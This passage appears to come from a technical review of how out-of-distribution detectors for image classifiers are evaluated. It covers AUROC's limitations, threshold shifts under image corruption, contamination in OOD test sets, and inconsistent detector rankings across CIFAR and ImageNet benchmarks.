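The comparison data can also differ from the OOD data in some irrelevant way. On the lunar lander, one of Mittag and colleagues' detectors had an AUROC of 90.1% in a test comparing scores before and after a disturbance began. But its scores also drift during undisturbed flights, where the same before-and-after labels gave an AUROC of 81.2%. When Mittag and colleagues compared disturbed and undisturbed flights at the same time steps, the detector's AUROC was 53.9%.

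### Moving a threshold from clean to corrupted images

An AUROC computed on clean images does not measure detection on corrupted ones. Even an AUROC computed on corrupted images can be high while the false alarm rate rises sharply, because the threshold was set on clean data. Suppose, for illustration, that scores are normally distributed with standard deviation 1, that clean ID scores have mean 0 and OOD scores have mean 3, and that corruption raises ID scores without changing their spread. The threshold that accepts 95% of clean ID images is 1.645.

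| Input | Mean score | Flagged at 1.645 | AUROC against OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean ID | 0 | 5% | 98.3% |
| Mildly corrupted ID | 1 | 26% | 92.1% |
| Heavily corrupted ID | 2 | 64% | 76.0% |
| OOD | 3 | 91% | – |

Mild corruption lowers AUROC by six points but increases false alarms fivefold. Raising the threshold until the detector accepts 95% of the mildly corrupted images would bring false alarms back down, but the share of OOD inputs it catches would fall from 91% to 64%.

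*Predicted Class Correction* (2026) indicates the size of the effect on real images. It studies conformal prediction, in which a classifier returns a set of labels meant to contain the true one with a chosen probability. A label enters the set only if it passes a threshold. When thresholds calibrated on clean images were tested on ImageNet-C, the share of images that received no label ranged from 6.3% for brightness at severity 3 to 75.7% for contrast at severity 5. It was 49.7% for the strongest defocus blur. A new-class detector that rejected the same images would be wrong every time, although an empty set is not itself an OOD flag.

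Thresholds can also miss their target without any corruption. *AgriSense* (2026), a decision-support system for a virtual greenhouse, fixes its threshold at the fifth percentile of validation confidence. The paper warns that accepting about 95% of validation data does not guarantee accepting 95% of new ID data. One reason is sampling error. For example, Zhang and colleagues hold out 1,000 CIFAR-10 images for validation, and a threshold set to flag 5% of a sample that size would usually flag about 3.6% to 6.4% of new images from the same source.

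A threshold can also be so high that alarms come late. On the lunar lander, the detector with the highest average AUROC scored each step by how badly a learned model predicted the lander's next state. Its alarm threshold was the highest score seen on held-out normal flights. When the lander's dynamics changed, this detector had an AUROC of 92.7% but took 297 of the remaining 334 steps on average to raise an alarm. A detector based on time-series features had a lower AUROC, 89.9%, but took only 27 steps.

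### Proposals to replace or supplement AUROC

AUROC ignores how far apart the ID and OOD scores are. If every ID input scores 0.49 and every OOD input 0.51, AUROC is 100%, the same as with scores of 0.1 and 0.9. But with the narrower gap, a small error in placing the threshold would make the detector flag every input or none. Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023), in *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance*, therefore propose the area under the threshold curve (AUTC). It averages the areas under two curves, which plot the share of ID inputs flagged and the share of OOD inputs missed against the threshold. A lower AUTC is better.

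For scores between 0 and 1, these areas are the mean ID score and one minus the mean OOD score. The ten photographs have a mean ID score of 0.317 and a mean OOD score of 0.638, which gives an AUTC of 34.0%. Squaring every score and the threshold changes none of the detector's decisions, but it raises AUTC to 35.9%. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues acknowledge this sensitivity. It is a serious drawback when comparing MSP with energy or distance scores, which don't naturally fall between 0 and 1, because the result depends on how someone rescales them.

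They tried the metric on two detectors for CIFAR-10, ODIN and SNGP. SNGP adds a distance-aware output layer to the network. The "missed" columns show the share of OOD images accepted when the threshold is set to accept 95% of CIFAR-10 images.

| OOD data | AUROC, ODIN | AUROC, SNGP | AUTC, ODIN | AUTC, SNGP | Missed, ODIN | Missed, SNGP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyImageNet | 99.11 | 97.38 | 33.57 | 26.42 | 4.30 | 14.11 |
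| LSUN (scenes) | 97.89 | 99.09 | 35.21 | 16.13 | 11.40 | 5.02 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 89.90 | 99.06 | 40.41 | 18.32 | 50.92 | 4.95 |

On TinyImageNet, SNGP has a better AUTC than ODIN even though it misses more than three times as many OOD images. AUROC agrees with the missed share in all three rows. A wide gap between ID and OOD scores may still make a threshold easier to choose, but Humblot-Renaux and colleagues leave open whether it leads to more robust detection. They recommend reporting AUTC together with error rates at one threshold, set without the OOD test data and used for every test set. The error rates still depend on how that threshold is set. When they set ODIN's threshold on CIFAR-100 images instead, the share of house numbers it missed fell from 50.9% to 17.0%, but it flagged 19.6% of ID images. *Out of Distribution Detection for Efficient Continual Learning in Quality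 Prediction* (2025), on arc welding, has since adopted AUTC to measure score separation.

In *Bounded AUKS*, Zhang and Du (2026) similarly object that five recent detectors of industrial defects have pixel-level AUROCs between 98.6% and 99.3%, which makes the problem look solved even though the detectors still locate defects imperfectly. Their basic measure, AUKS, adds up TPR minus FPR over all thresholds. For scores between 0 and 1, AUKS equals the mean OOD score minus the mean ID score, or 1 − 2 × AUTC, so it ranks detectors exactly as AUTC does.

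The bounded version averages TPR minus FPR only over thresholds that an engineer might plausibly choose. The lower limit is the median normal score plus a multiple of the typical deviation from it. The upper limit comes from a statistical model of the highest normal scores, with the nominal false alarm rate set to 1%. These limits exclude thresholds that flag nearly everything or nearly nothing, and they can be set without anomalies. But they add two adjustable settings, and at a nominal rate of 10% the upper limit can drop below the lower one. The experiments cover nine models on industrial defects, so they don't test the measure's value for new-class detection.

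Zhang and Du also review simpler measures, including the share of defects caught at a 2% false positive rate, a measure that Baitieva and colleagues proposed in 2025. Zhang and Du object that it doesn't show how a detector performs under other operating conditions, but that matters little to a user whose limit is a 2% false positive rate.

Other proposals combine several qualities in one number. *Semantically Coherent Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) reports the correct classification rate at a chosen false positive rate. This measures the classifier and the detector together, so a more accurate classifier can raise the figure even if the detector is no better. *OpenMIBOOD* uses the harmonic mean of AUPR-In and AUPR-Out, which penalises a detector that scores poorly on either one but depends on the share of OOD images in the test set.

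### The minimum set of figures

None of these proposals removes the need for error rates at a threshold someone could actually set. A claimed gain over MSP should come with at least the following figures for both detectors, on the same classifier:

- AUROC for each part of the ID data (clean, corrupted, restyled) against each OOD test set, with the number of images in each.
- The share of each OOD set accepted at one threshold, fixed in advance on clean ID validation images to flag 5% of them or whatever share the user can afford.
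- The share of each part of the ID test data flagged at that same threshold.
- Precision at the OOD frequency expected in use or, if nobody knows it, at several stated frequencies.

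## Choosing out-of-distribution test sets

All these figures depend on the OOD images in the test. A detector can beat MSP on a test set without being better at recognising new classes, for example because the OOD images contain objects from classes the classifier was trained on or come from a different source than the ID images. Researchers have built cleaner test sets to avoid these problems, and some well-known gains have shrunk or disappeared on them.

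### Known objects in OOD images

*In or Out?* counts an image as OOD for an ImageNet-1K classifier only if it shows no object from the 1,000 training classes, even in the background. Test sets break this rule in two ways. In categorical contamination, a test class overlaps with a training class. For example, Places has the class "hayfield", while ImageNet-1K has "hay". Yang and colleagues found "pastry dough" in ImageNet-O, a set of deliberately difficult images, although "dough" is a training class. In incidental contamination, the test class is new but an image also shows an object from a training class, such as a plane in a photo of the sky or a zebra in a picture labelled "striped".

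The NINCO paper checked 400 random images from each of twelve older test sets for known objects, ignoring unclear cases. The cleaned samples contain only images in which it found none. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) later measured how much this cleaning changes the results of EVA02-L, a large pretrained vision transformer. In the table, "accepted" is the lowest share of OOD images that any of 21 detectors accepted at a threshold that accepts 95% of ID images.

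| Test set | Images with known objects (%) | Accepted, full set (%) | Accepted, cleaned sample (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Places | 59.5 | 25.3 | 9.2 |
| Species | 57.0 | 40.2 | 15.1 |
| SSB-easy | 53.4 | 30.0 | 7.3 |
| SSB-hard | 41.6 | 33.1 | 24.0 |
| C-OOD | 38.2 | 13.8 | 9.0 |
| ImageNet-1K-OOD (not ImageNet-OOD) | 32.1 | 48.2 | 35.7 |
| 360OpenSet | 26.9 | 11.9 | 7.2 |
| Textures | 25.6 | 21.2 | 9.7 |
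| ImageNet-O | 20.2 | 18.0 | 12.3 |
| OpenImage-O | 4.9 | 5.8 | 4.3 |
| iNaturalist plants | 2.5 | 1.2 | 0.5 |

The twelfth set, a version of Textures without four overlapping categories, still had known objects in 20.0% of its images.

Contamination usually makes detectors look worse than they are, but it can also reverse a comparison. Suppose 57% of a set's images show known objects. Detector A accepts 20% of the true OOD images and 95% of the others. Detector B is worse on both counts, accepting 30% and 70%. If every acceptance is scored as an error, A's error rate is 63% and B's is 53%, so B appears to be ten points better. *In or Out?* gives a real example with MSP. A vision transformer recognised the oranges behind a flying fox and accepted the image, which counted as an error. A ResNet-50 predicted "squirrel monkey" with low confidence and flagged the image, which counted as correct.

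An uncleaned test set can also hide part of a real gain. When the NINCO team cleaned the Species sample, the share of images accepted with a vision transformer fell by 25.6 points for MSP and 33.2 points for the Mahalanobis distance, a shift of 7.6 points in favour of the Mahalanobis distance.

The Places figures suggest that detectors often flag images that contain known objects. Such images make up 59.5% of the set. If EVA02-L's best detector had accepted them at the 95% rate for ordinary ID images, it would have accepted at least 0.95 × 59.5% = 56.5% of the set. It accepted 25.3%, so it must have flagged more than half of the images with known objects, and each of those flags counted as a success. Some users may want such images flagged, for instance if the known object is tiny and far away, so a definition of the target needs a rule for background objects.

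A more drastic error is to use a training class as the OOD class. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, 2026) describes a test on scanned documents that treated memos as OOD, although the data used to train the classifier and fit the detectors included memos. KNN had an AUROC of 63.4%, the Mahalanobis distance 55.5%, and a detector based on disturbing the network's internal connections 32.6%. After Balachandran removed the memos and retrained the classifier, the figures were 92.4%, 93.7% and 91.1%. The Mahalanobis distance now ranked first instead of KNN, and the gap between the best and worst detectors fell from 31 points to less than three.

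Balachandran proposes a test for this error. It flags an OOD class if a simple classifier trained with labels can separate the class almost perfectly from the ID data, but no ordinary detector reaches an AUROC of 65%. The test caught 18 of 20 deliberate leaks and raised one false alarm in 32 clean settings. Among 24 standard dataset pairs, it flagged only CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10, which Balachandran attributes to the pair's difficulty. These results come from one researcher's preprint, but they suggest that the error is uncommon when the OOD images come from a separate dataset.

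### Clues that have nothing to do with class

LSUN-R and TIN-R, two older test sets for CIFAR classifiers, contain images from the LSUN scene collection and Tiny ImageNet, shrunk to CIFAR's 32 × 32 pixels. Shrinking an image without smoothing it first can leave jagged edges and speckle. If the CIFAR images lack these artefacts, a detector can separate the two sets by pixel patterns alone. Researchers can check for this by shrinking larger photographs of the CIFAR classes in the same way and seeing whether the detector flags them too.

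ImageNet-O has a different bias, because it includes only images that a ResNet-50 assigned to an ImageNet class with high confidence. MSP relies on confidence, so this selection puts it at a disadvantage, at least on similar networks. Part of a method's gain over MSP on ImageNet-O may therefore come from the selection.

Images from another collection can also differ in framing, background and style. Yang and colleagues took a photograph of an ostrich that a ResNet-50 classified correctly. MSP, energy, ViM and ReAct all scored it as more familiar than 99% of the images in ImageNet-OOD. Zooming in left the label unchanged and the confidence at 98%. The zoomed photograph still scored as more familiar than 95.3% of ImageNet-OOD images under MSP, but only 83.7% under energy, 61.6% under ViM and 61.4% under ReAct. This is only one image, but if OOD photographs were generally framed more tightly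 than ID ones, a detector this sensitive to zoom could beat MSP by detecting the framing rather than the new classes.

### How researchers built cleaner sets

The Semantic Shift Benchmark (SSB), from 2022, controls how closely new classes resemble the training classes. It has an easy set and a hard set, chosen by the distance between classes in WordNet, the tree of concepts from which ImageNet takes its class names. OpenOOD uses a version of SSB-hard with 980 classes. However, selecting classes by distance does not exclude known objects. For example, "rainbow lorikeet" is one of the benchmark's classes, although "lorikeet" is a training class. The NINCO team found high contamination rates in both sets.

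*In or Out?* argues that people must check every image to make a test set clean and difficult, because an automatic filter would have to solve the same detection problem that the set is meant to test. WordNet alone is unreliable for finding overlapping classes. For example, "police dog" is neither above nor below any other dog class in the tree, but most of its images show German shepherds.

To build NINCO, the team chose 64 classes and checked them against dictionary definitions, species records and Wikipedia. They excluded anything that fitted even one keyword of a training class. For example, they excluded the Sumatran orangutan because one training class has the keyword "orangutan", even though that class's scientific name refers only to the Bornean species. The team then inspected each image next to a vision transformer's five most likely ImageNet classes, as a reminder of what to look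 for. They removed images with partly visible known objects, doubtful cases and pictures that didn't show the new object itself, such as those of animal tracks. This left 5,879 images. Of the 64 classes, 35 came from the Species dataset.

NINCO's images come from several collections, so they may still differ from ImageNet in style. Yang and colleagues built ImageNet-OOD to reduce that difference, drawing its images from ImageNet-21K, the larger collection that contains ImageNet-1K and was assembled in the same way. They removed all training classes, every class above or below them in the WordNet hierarchy, and the branch under "organism", where the hierarchy is inconsistent.

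That left 5,074 candidate classes, too many to compare with all 1,000 training classes. Yang and colleagues therefore considered only classes that share a direct parent with a training class, such as "oven" for "microwave", and compared 13,831 pairs by eye. They rejected pairs that people cannot reliably tell apart, such as violas and violins, and selected 1,000 classes. They then dropped classes that a classifier might reasonably treat as variants of what it had learnt. For example, a classifier trained only on dogs and vehicles may have learnt only to separate animals from vehicles, so it is unclear whether a cat is new to it. Finally, they checked the images most similar to those in ImageNet-1K, which left 31,807 images in 637 classes.

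Detectors run on ResNet-50s with random weights, which have learnt nothing about any class, had an AUROC close to 50% on ImageNet-OOD but above chance on blurred ID images. This suggests that no simple pixel-level difference separates ImageNet-OOD from the ID images. But cleaning also narrowed the set, and its class list contains no animal species. Results on it are therefore weak evidence of whether a detector will suit a wildlife survey, for which NINCO is more relevant.

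### Gains on OpenImage-O and ImageNet-OOD

Yang and colleagues tested the same detectors on OpenImage-O and ImageNet-OOD, with ordinary ImageNet-1K images as in-distribution data. The table gives each detector's AUROC for new-class detection, averaged over 13 convolutional networks. Maximum cosine uses the angle between an image's features and each class's weights, and ASH-B is a variant of ASH.

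| Detector | OpenImage-O (%) | Gain over MSP | ImageNet-OOD (%) | Gain over MSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 84.6 | – | 79.8 | – |
| Maximum cosine | 85.8 | +1.2 | 80.7 | +0.9 |
| Energy | 87.6 | +3.0 | 79.9 | +0.1 |
| Maximum logit | 87.9 | +3.3 | 80.5 | +0.7 |
| ViM | 88.9 | +4.3 | 79.8 | 0.0 |
| ASH-B | 90.1 | +5.5 | 79.5 | −0.3 |

The detector with the largest gain on OpenImage-O was slightly worse than MSP on ImageNet-OOD. The other three detectors in the experiment, Mahalanobis, KNN and ReAct, did worse than MSP on both sets. On a single ResNet-50, the gain from ODIN without input perturbation similarly fell from 3.4 points to 1.2.

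Yang and colleagues attribute the lost gains to covariate shift in OpenImage-O. They looked at the images on which MSP and the newer detectors disagreed most. ViM tended to flag images that looked like textures, and ASH-B images that looked like text, whatever their class. Such images were more prominent in OpenImage-O than in ImageNet-OOD. Contamination is unlikely to be the cause, since only 4.9% of the inspected OpenImage-O images contained known objects.

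The two sets differ in their classes as well as their image sources, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the source. ImageNet-OOD consists largely of close relatives of the training classes, which could reduce gains even if all the images came from one source. A direct test would keep the classes fixed and compare photographs of them from both collections. The results still show that a gain on OpenImage-O doesn't guarantee a gain in new-class detection in general.

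### Near-OOD and far-OOD

Benchmarks often report results separately for near-OOD sets, which should be hard to tell from ID data, and far-OOD sets, which should be easy. Researchers label a set as near or far based on either its content or its measured difficulty.

Zhang and colleagues use image content to separate near-OOD from far-OOD test sets in the CIFAR benchmarks. With CIFAR-10 as ID data, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet are near-OOD because they also show individual objects. Digits, textures and scenes are far-OOD. The survey *Towards Open World Detection* (2025) defines near-OOD and far-OOD the same way. *FindMeIfYouCan* (2025) adds a "farther" group for models that locate objects in images.

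In *Raising the Bar on the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Mukhoti, Lin and colleagues (2022) distinguish two aspects of an image's content, its appearance and its class. They call images near-OOD if they look like ID images but belong to a new class, and far-OOD if they differ in both respects. They also object that no measure of nearness is independent of a model. But they generate near-OOD images that stay visually close to ID images while a group of classifiers disagrees about them as much as possible, so what counts as a new class still depends partly on models.

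ImageNet-1K covers so many subjects that Zhang and colleagues thought dividing the test sets by content would be too ambiguous. They instead used detector results to label SSB-hard and NINCO as near-OOD, and iNaturalist, Textures and OpenImage-O as far-OOD. *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) still uses this division.

Grouping test sets by difficulty makes the "near" and "far" labels depend on the classifiers and detectors that researchers used. With a ResNet-50, the best of Rozumnyi and colleagues' 21 detectors accepted 59.4% of NINCO, the "near" set, and 33.7% of Textures, the "far" set, as the labels suggest. With EVA02-L, the best detectors accepted 16.9% of NINCO and 21.2% of Textures, so the "far" set was harder. On the cleaned sample of Textures, the share fell to 9.7%, which restored the expected order. Textures had apparently looked harder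 because some of its images contained known objects.

The labels can also become circular. If researchers move a near-OOD set to the far-OOD group because a new detector solves it, the near-OOD average changes even though no detector has changed. Results for individual classes avoid this problem and show which new classes a detector misses, which the near-OOD label does not. On NINCO, a vision transformer with the Mahalanobis distance accepted 98% of Galápagos fur seals, which it often confused with sea lions, and 84% of donuts, which it confused with bagels.

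### Test sets from 2025 and 2026

Rozumnyi and colleagues found images in the ImageNet-1K validation set that belong to none of its classes. A recent relabelling project had left 2,597 of the 50,000 images without an ImageNet class. Two annotators examined each one, using a language model's description, reverse image search and similar training classes, and a third helped settle disagreements. They confirmed 655 images as OOD. One shows a Denison barb, a freshwater fish, which ImageNet had labelled "electric ray". Another 962 images showed a training class, and 980 remained ambiguous. Of the 474 images that the earlier project had explicitly marked as belonging to no ImageNet class, 197 contained an object from one.

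The 655 images form Fi-ImageNet-1k. They went through the same collection process as the in-distribution images, unlike the images in NINCO and OpenImage-O. The table shows AUROCs on this set. Relative Mahalanobis++ scales all feature vectors to the same length and compares each vector's distance to the nearest class with its distance to the training data as a whole.

| Classifier | MSP | Maximum logit | ViM | Relative Mahalanobis++ |
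|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 71.8 | 71.8 | 71.4 | 74.2 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 73.7 | 72.8 | 76.8 | 80.3 |
| ViT-B/16 | 75.5 | 78.6 | 79.5 | 81.1 |
| EVA02-L | 74.4 | 72.0 | 81.9 | 84.2 |

With the ResNet-50, maximum logit and ViM do no better than MSP, much as on ImageNet-OOD. The other three classifiers were trained on a larger collection before ImageNet-1K, and with them ViM outperforms MSP by 3.1 to 7.5 points. A test set from the same source therefore does not eliminate every gain, and the loss of gains on ImageNet-OOD may be specific to the kind of network that Yang and colleagues tested. Even the best result, from relative Mahalanobis++ with EVA02-L, wrongly accepts 65.0% of the new-class images, compared with 70.5% for MSP with the same classifier.

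Fi-ImageNet-1k has its own bias, because it contains only images that ImageNet's labellers got wrong. It is also small, and Rozumnyi and colleagues calculate that sampling error could shift an acceptance rate by almost four percentage points in either direction.

The set also reversed a ranking of detectors for models trained on images and text. NegLabel compares an image with the names of the ID classes and with a list of other names, and flags the image as OOD if too much of its similarity is to the other names. For the other names, Rozumnyi and colleagues tried a list from WordNet and a list of close relatives of each training class, written by the language model GPT-5.4. These are the shares of OOD images accepted at a threshold that accepts 95% of ID images, averaged over eight models.

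| Test set | WordNet list (%) | Close relatives (%) |
|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist plants | 1.2 | 40.4 |
| NINCO | 44.9 | 50.4 |
| ImageNet-OOD | 66.3 | 55.5 |
| Fi-ImageNet-1k | 74.6 | 58.6 |

NINCO and ImageNet-OOD are both hand-checked, yet they favour different lists. Removing contamination does not settle which new classes a test should contain.

*ICONIC-444* (2026) uses 3.1 million images from an industrial setting. It criticizes NINCO and ImageNet-OOD for offering no explicit control over how fine the differences between in-distribution and out-of-distribution classes are.

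### Whether to leave covariate shift out

Removing covariate shift makes a test easier to interpret but less like real use. A wildlife survey that expands into a new region will photograph new species against unfamiliar vegetation, using new cameras. A detector that reacts to the background might then catch the new species. Yang and colleagues caution that they cannot guarantee ImageNet-OOD results are valid for every safety-critical application.

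The usual response is to test the two shifts separately. In the survey, the detector could be tested on new species photographed by old cameras and on known species photographed by new cameras. A detector that reacts only to the background would miss the new species and wrongly flag the known ones. The same detector would look excellent if the test included only new species from new cameras and known species from old cameras. Zhang and colleagues' full-spectrum benchmarks add covariate-shifted ID images for this reason, and Mukhoti and colleagues generate a separate set for each shift.

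Testing new species and new cameras separately leaves out images of new species from new cameras. The survey can cover these by comparing them with images of known species from the same cameras, so that a detector can't use the background to tell new species from known ones.

Test sets made of photographs also leave out simple faults such as a blocked lens, so *In or Out?* adds synthetic images that any detector should flag. On a ConvNeXt trained only on ImageNet-1K, ViM and the Mahalanobis distance accepted every all-black, all-white and grey image as in-distribution, while MSP accepted none. The paper suggests that a detector fails such a test if it accepts more than 10% of the images.

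### Checklist for inspecting a test set

- **Known objects:** Decide whether a known object in the background makes an image ID. Then inspect about 400 random images and report how many are ID and how many are unclear. A sample of that size gives the ID share to within about five percentage points.
- **Class overlap:** Look for OOD classes that are broader or narrower versions of a training class, and for pairs that people can't tell apart in a photograph.
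- **Leaks:** Confirm that no OOD class appears in the data used to train the classifier or fit the detector. An AUROC far below 50% is a reason to check again.
- **Processing:** Give ID and OOD images the same resizing, cropping and compression. Then score both with an untrained network, where an AUROC far from 50% points to a difference in pixels.
- **Selection:** Find out whether anyone chose the images using a classifier's confidence or a detector's score.
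- **Source:** Compare the gain on a set from the same source as the ID data with the gain on a set from elsewhere. If only the second gain is large, look at the images on which the detector and MSP disagree most.
- **Grouping:** State whether "near" and "far" refer to content or measured difficulty and, for difficulty, name the classifiers and detectors used.
- **Coverage:** Check that the set contains the kinds of new classes that users expect, with enough images to measure the claimed gain.

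## Comparing methods across datasets

A well-made test set shows whether a detector beats MSP for one set of training classes. The detector is better in general only if it also beats MSP with other training classes and other OOD images. Zhang, Yang and colleagues ran almost 40 methods on four ID datasets for OpenOOD v1.5, and no method did best on all four. Such a comparison is informative only if no method has an unfair advantage, so much of their protocol specifies which data a method may use.

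### Rules for a fair comparison

Many detectors have settings to tune, such as the cap in ReAct or the number k in KNN. Tuning them on the OOD test images inflates the result, and Zhang and colleagues list the original ODIN and Mahalanobis papers among those that did so. OpenOOD v1.5 uses separate images for tuning and runs the final test with the setting that has the highest AUROC on them. For the CIFAR datasets, the tuning images are 1,000 ID images and 1,000 Tiny ImageNet images from 20 classes that do not appear in the test. For ImageNet-1K, they are 5,000 ID images and 1,763 images from OpenImage-O.

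This rule keeps classes separate but allows them to come from the same image collection. The rest of Tiny ImageNet is a near-OOD test set for CIFAR classifiers, and the rest of OpenImage-O is a far-OOD test set for ImageNet classifiers. A method could therefore adapt to the look of a collection without access to its test classes. A gain on sets from other sources, such as NINCO, is better evidence that the gain holds across datasets.

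Methods that train with outlier data need a similar rule. If the outliers include the OOD test classes, the network only has to learn an ordinary classification task. The first version of OpenOOD allowed this overlap. For version 1.5, Zhang and colleagues started with the 800 ImageNet-1K classes that are not in Tiny ImageNet, removed 203 related to the CIFAR classes and used the remaining 597 as outliers.

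Even with separate classes, the choice of outliers affects the result. With CIFAR-100 as ID data, outlier exposure, an early method of this kind, had an AUROC of 88.30% on near-OOD data, compared with 80.27% for MSP and 81.05% for the best post-hoc detector. On far-OOD data its AUROC was 81.41%, lower than that of ViM, KNN and several other methods. Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to the outliers' resemblance to Tiny ImageNet, one of the two near-OOD sets. If outlier exposure did no better than MSP on CIFAR-10, the other set, its average gain of eight points over MSP would imply a 16-point gain on Tiny ImageNet.

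Results on the other two ID datasets fit this explanation less well. With CIFAR-10 as ID data, outlier exposure beat MSP by 6.8 points on near-OOD data and by 5.3 on far-OOD data, so it also helped with images unlike the outliers. On ImageNet-200, it beat MSP by 1.5 points on near-OOD data but trailed it by 1.1 on far-OOD data.

Comparisons of post-hoc detectors should use the same trained classifier for every detector. On near-OOD data for ImageNet-1K, ASH beats MSP by 2.2 points with a standard ResNet-50 and by 4.7 points with one trained with AugMix, which blends training images with altered copies of themselves. Comparing ASH on the AugMix network with MSP on the standard one would suggest a gain of 6.1 points.

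Training-time methods cannot use the same classifier as other methods, so their results should include ID accuracy. UDG, which trains with outlier data, beat MSP by 1.9 points on near-OOD data for CIFAR-10, but its classifier mislabelled 7.6% of ID images, compared with 4.9% for the standard classifier.

Training each network several times matters because AUROC can change from one run to the next. Tajwar and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 for 50 to 500 epochs, with three networks at each length, and tested them with images of house numbers as OOD data. AUROC varied much more between runs than accuracy did. Beyond 200 epochs, accuracy kept rising while AUROC seemed to fall.

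On datasets other than ImageNet-1K, Zhang and colleagues trained three networks per method and reported the mean and standard deviation. A 95% confidence interval from three runs extends about 2.5 standard deviations either side of the mean. For comparing two post-hoc detectors, the useful standard deviation is that of their difference, because both score the same three networks and their results may rise and fall together. Zhang and colleagues report only each detector's own standard deviation. On ImageNet-1K, they tested post-hoc detectors on a single pretrained ResNet-50, so a small gain there could disappear with another training run.

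### Sixteen dataset pairs

In 2021, Tajwar and colleagues tested whether ODIN and the Mahalanobis distance beat MSP, as they were reputed to. They trained ResNet-34s separately on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and images of house numbers, then tested all the detectors on the same networks. Each training set was paired with five or six OOD sets, for 16 pairs in total. They first fixed the settings of ODIN and the Mahalanobis distance without OOD data. They then repeated the test with networks trained on a tenth of the data, and again with settings tuned on OOD images.

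| Pairs won, out of 16 | All training data | A tenth of the data | All data, tuned on OOD | A tenth, tuned on OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ODIN beats MSP | 14 | 13 | 14 | 16 |
| Mahalanobis beats MSP | 14 | 7 | 14 | 10 |
| Mahalanobis beats ODIN | 12 | 3 | 11 | 6 |

With fixed settings, no method beat any other on all 16 dataset pairs. Whether ODIN or the Mahalanobis distance did better also depended on the amount of training data. Tajwar and colleagues attribute this to the covariance matrix used in the Mahalanobis distance, which is hard to estimate from few examples. A ResNet-34 has 512 features, so the matrix has 131,328 distinct entries, while a tenth of the CIFAR-10 training set is 5,000 images. But with less data, the classifiers' accuracy also fell, from 79% to 37% on CIFAR-100, and the experiment does not show how much this drop contributed to the change in ranking.

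Six of the 16 pairs use TIN-R or LSUN-R, the sets with resizing artefacts, which Zhang and colleagues later excluded. With all the training data, the Mahalanobis distance beat ODIN on all six. On the other ten pairs it was barely ahead, winning six and losing four.

The win counts greatly understate how much tuning on OOD samples changed some results. For each dataset pair, Tajwar and colleagues tried 44 settings of ODIN and 11 of the Mahalanobis distance, and kept each method's best setting. The tuned figures therefore show what a method could reach if the best setting were known in advance, and users should not expect to match them. Tuning raised ODIN's AUROC from 55.5% to 93.5% when the training data was a tenth of CIFAR-10 and the OOD data was house numbers. MSP had 60.5%, so ODIN went from five points behind to 33 points ahead.

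Tuning could also reverse the order of two methods. With all of CIFAR-100 as training data and house numbers as OOD data, the Mahalanobis distance scored 88.1% and ODIN 81.2% before tuning, but afterwards the Mahalanobis distance scored 94.3% and ODIN 96.2%. The best settings did not transfer well either. For networks trained on a tenth of CIFAR-10, the best size of ODIN's input perturbation was 0.05 with house numbers as OOD data and 0.0005 with CIFAR-100, so a user who does not know what OOD data will arrive cannot choose the best size.

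Tajwar and colleagues conclude, partly from two artificial datasets, that OOD detection is too broad a problem for one method to perform best in every setting. They recommend looking for narrower settings in which methods perform consistently.

### Gains over MSP on four ID datasets

Zhang and colleagues' main results extend the comparison to ImageNet. The table gives each detector's gain over MSP in AUROC points, calculated from their figures. Temperature scaling is MSP with the logits divided by a constant before the softmax. The classifier is a ResNet-18 for the first three datasets and a ResNet-50 for ImageNet-1K.

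| Detector | CIFAR-10 near | CIFAR-10 far | CIFAR-100 near | CIFAR-100 far | ImageNet-200 near | ImageNet-200 far | ImageNet-1K near | ImageNet-1K far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | +0.1 | +0.2 | +0.6 | +1.0 | +0.4 | +0.7 | +1.1 | +2.3 |
| Maximum logit | −0.5 | +0.4 | +0.8 | +1.9 | −0.4 | +1.0 | +0.4 | +4.3 |
| Energy | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.6 | +2.0 | −0.8 | +0.7 | −0.1 | +4.2 |
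| Mahalanobis | −3.8 | −1.0 | −21.6 | −8.4 | −21.4 | −15.4 | −20.6 | −11.0 |
| KNN | +2.6 | +2.2 | −0.1 | +4.6 | −1.8 | +3.0 | −4.9 | +5.0 |
| ViM | +0.7 | +2.8 | −5.3 | +3.9 | −4.7 | +1.1 | −3.9 | +7.5 |
| ReAct | −0.9 | −0.3 | +0.5 | +2.6 | −1.5 | +2.2 | +1.4 | +8.4 |
| ASH | −12.8 | −12.2 | −2.1 | +2.8 | −1.0 | +3.8 | +2.2 | +10.5 |

Comparing two methods on a single result can be misleading. ASH leads MSP by 10.5 points on far-OOD data for ImageNet-1K but trails it by 12.8 points on near-OOD data for CIFAR-10. On near-OOD data, KNN leads MSP by 2.6 points for CIFAR-10 but trails it by 4.9 points for ImageNet-1K.

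Gains over MSP hold across datasets more often on far-OOD data than on near-OOD data. Temperature scaling, the maximum logit, energy, KNN and ViM beat MSP on far-OOD data for all four datasets. Of the 19 post-hoc detectors with results on every dataset (including MSP), only temperature scaling beats MSP on near-OOD data for all four. It is also a minimal change to MSP, and its near-OOD gain on CIFAR-10 is 0.06 points, well below the standard deviations of MSP (0.25) and temperature scaling (0.31).

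Training-time methods are no more consistent. On near-OOD data, LogitNorm, which normalises the logit vector, beats MSP by 4.3 points on CIFAR-10 but trails it by 1.8 on CIFAR-100, 0.7 on ImageNet-200 and 1.4 on ImageNet-1K.

### How well one dataset predicts another

Spearman's rank correlation summarises whether two datasets put the detectors in the same order. It is 1 for identical orders, about 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. To compute it, rank the n detectors from best to worst on each dataset, take the difference d between each detector's two ranks, and insert the squares into

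ρ = 1 − 6 × Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

The table compares the 19 post-hoc detectors by near-OOD AUROC on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-1K. KL matching compares an input's predicted probabilities with a typical set of probabilities.

| Detector | Rank on CIFAR-10 | Rank on ImageNet-1K | d² |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASH | 16 | 1 | 225 |
| KNN | 1 | 15 | 196 |
| ViM | 3 | 14 | 121 |
| KL matching | 14 | 5 | 81 |
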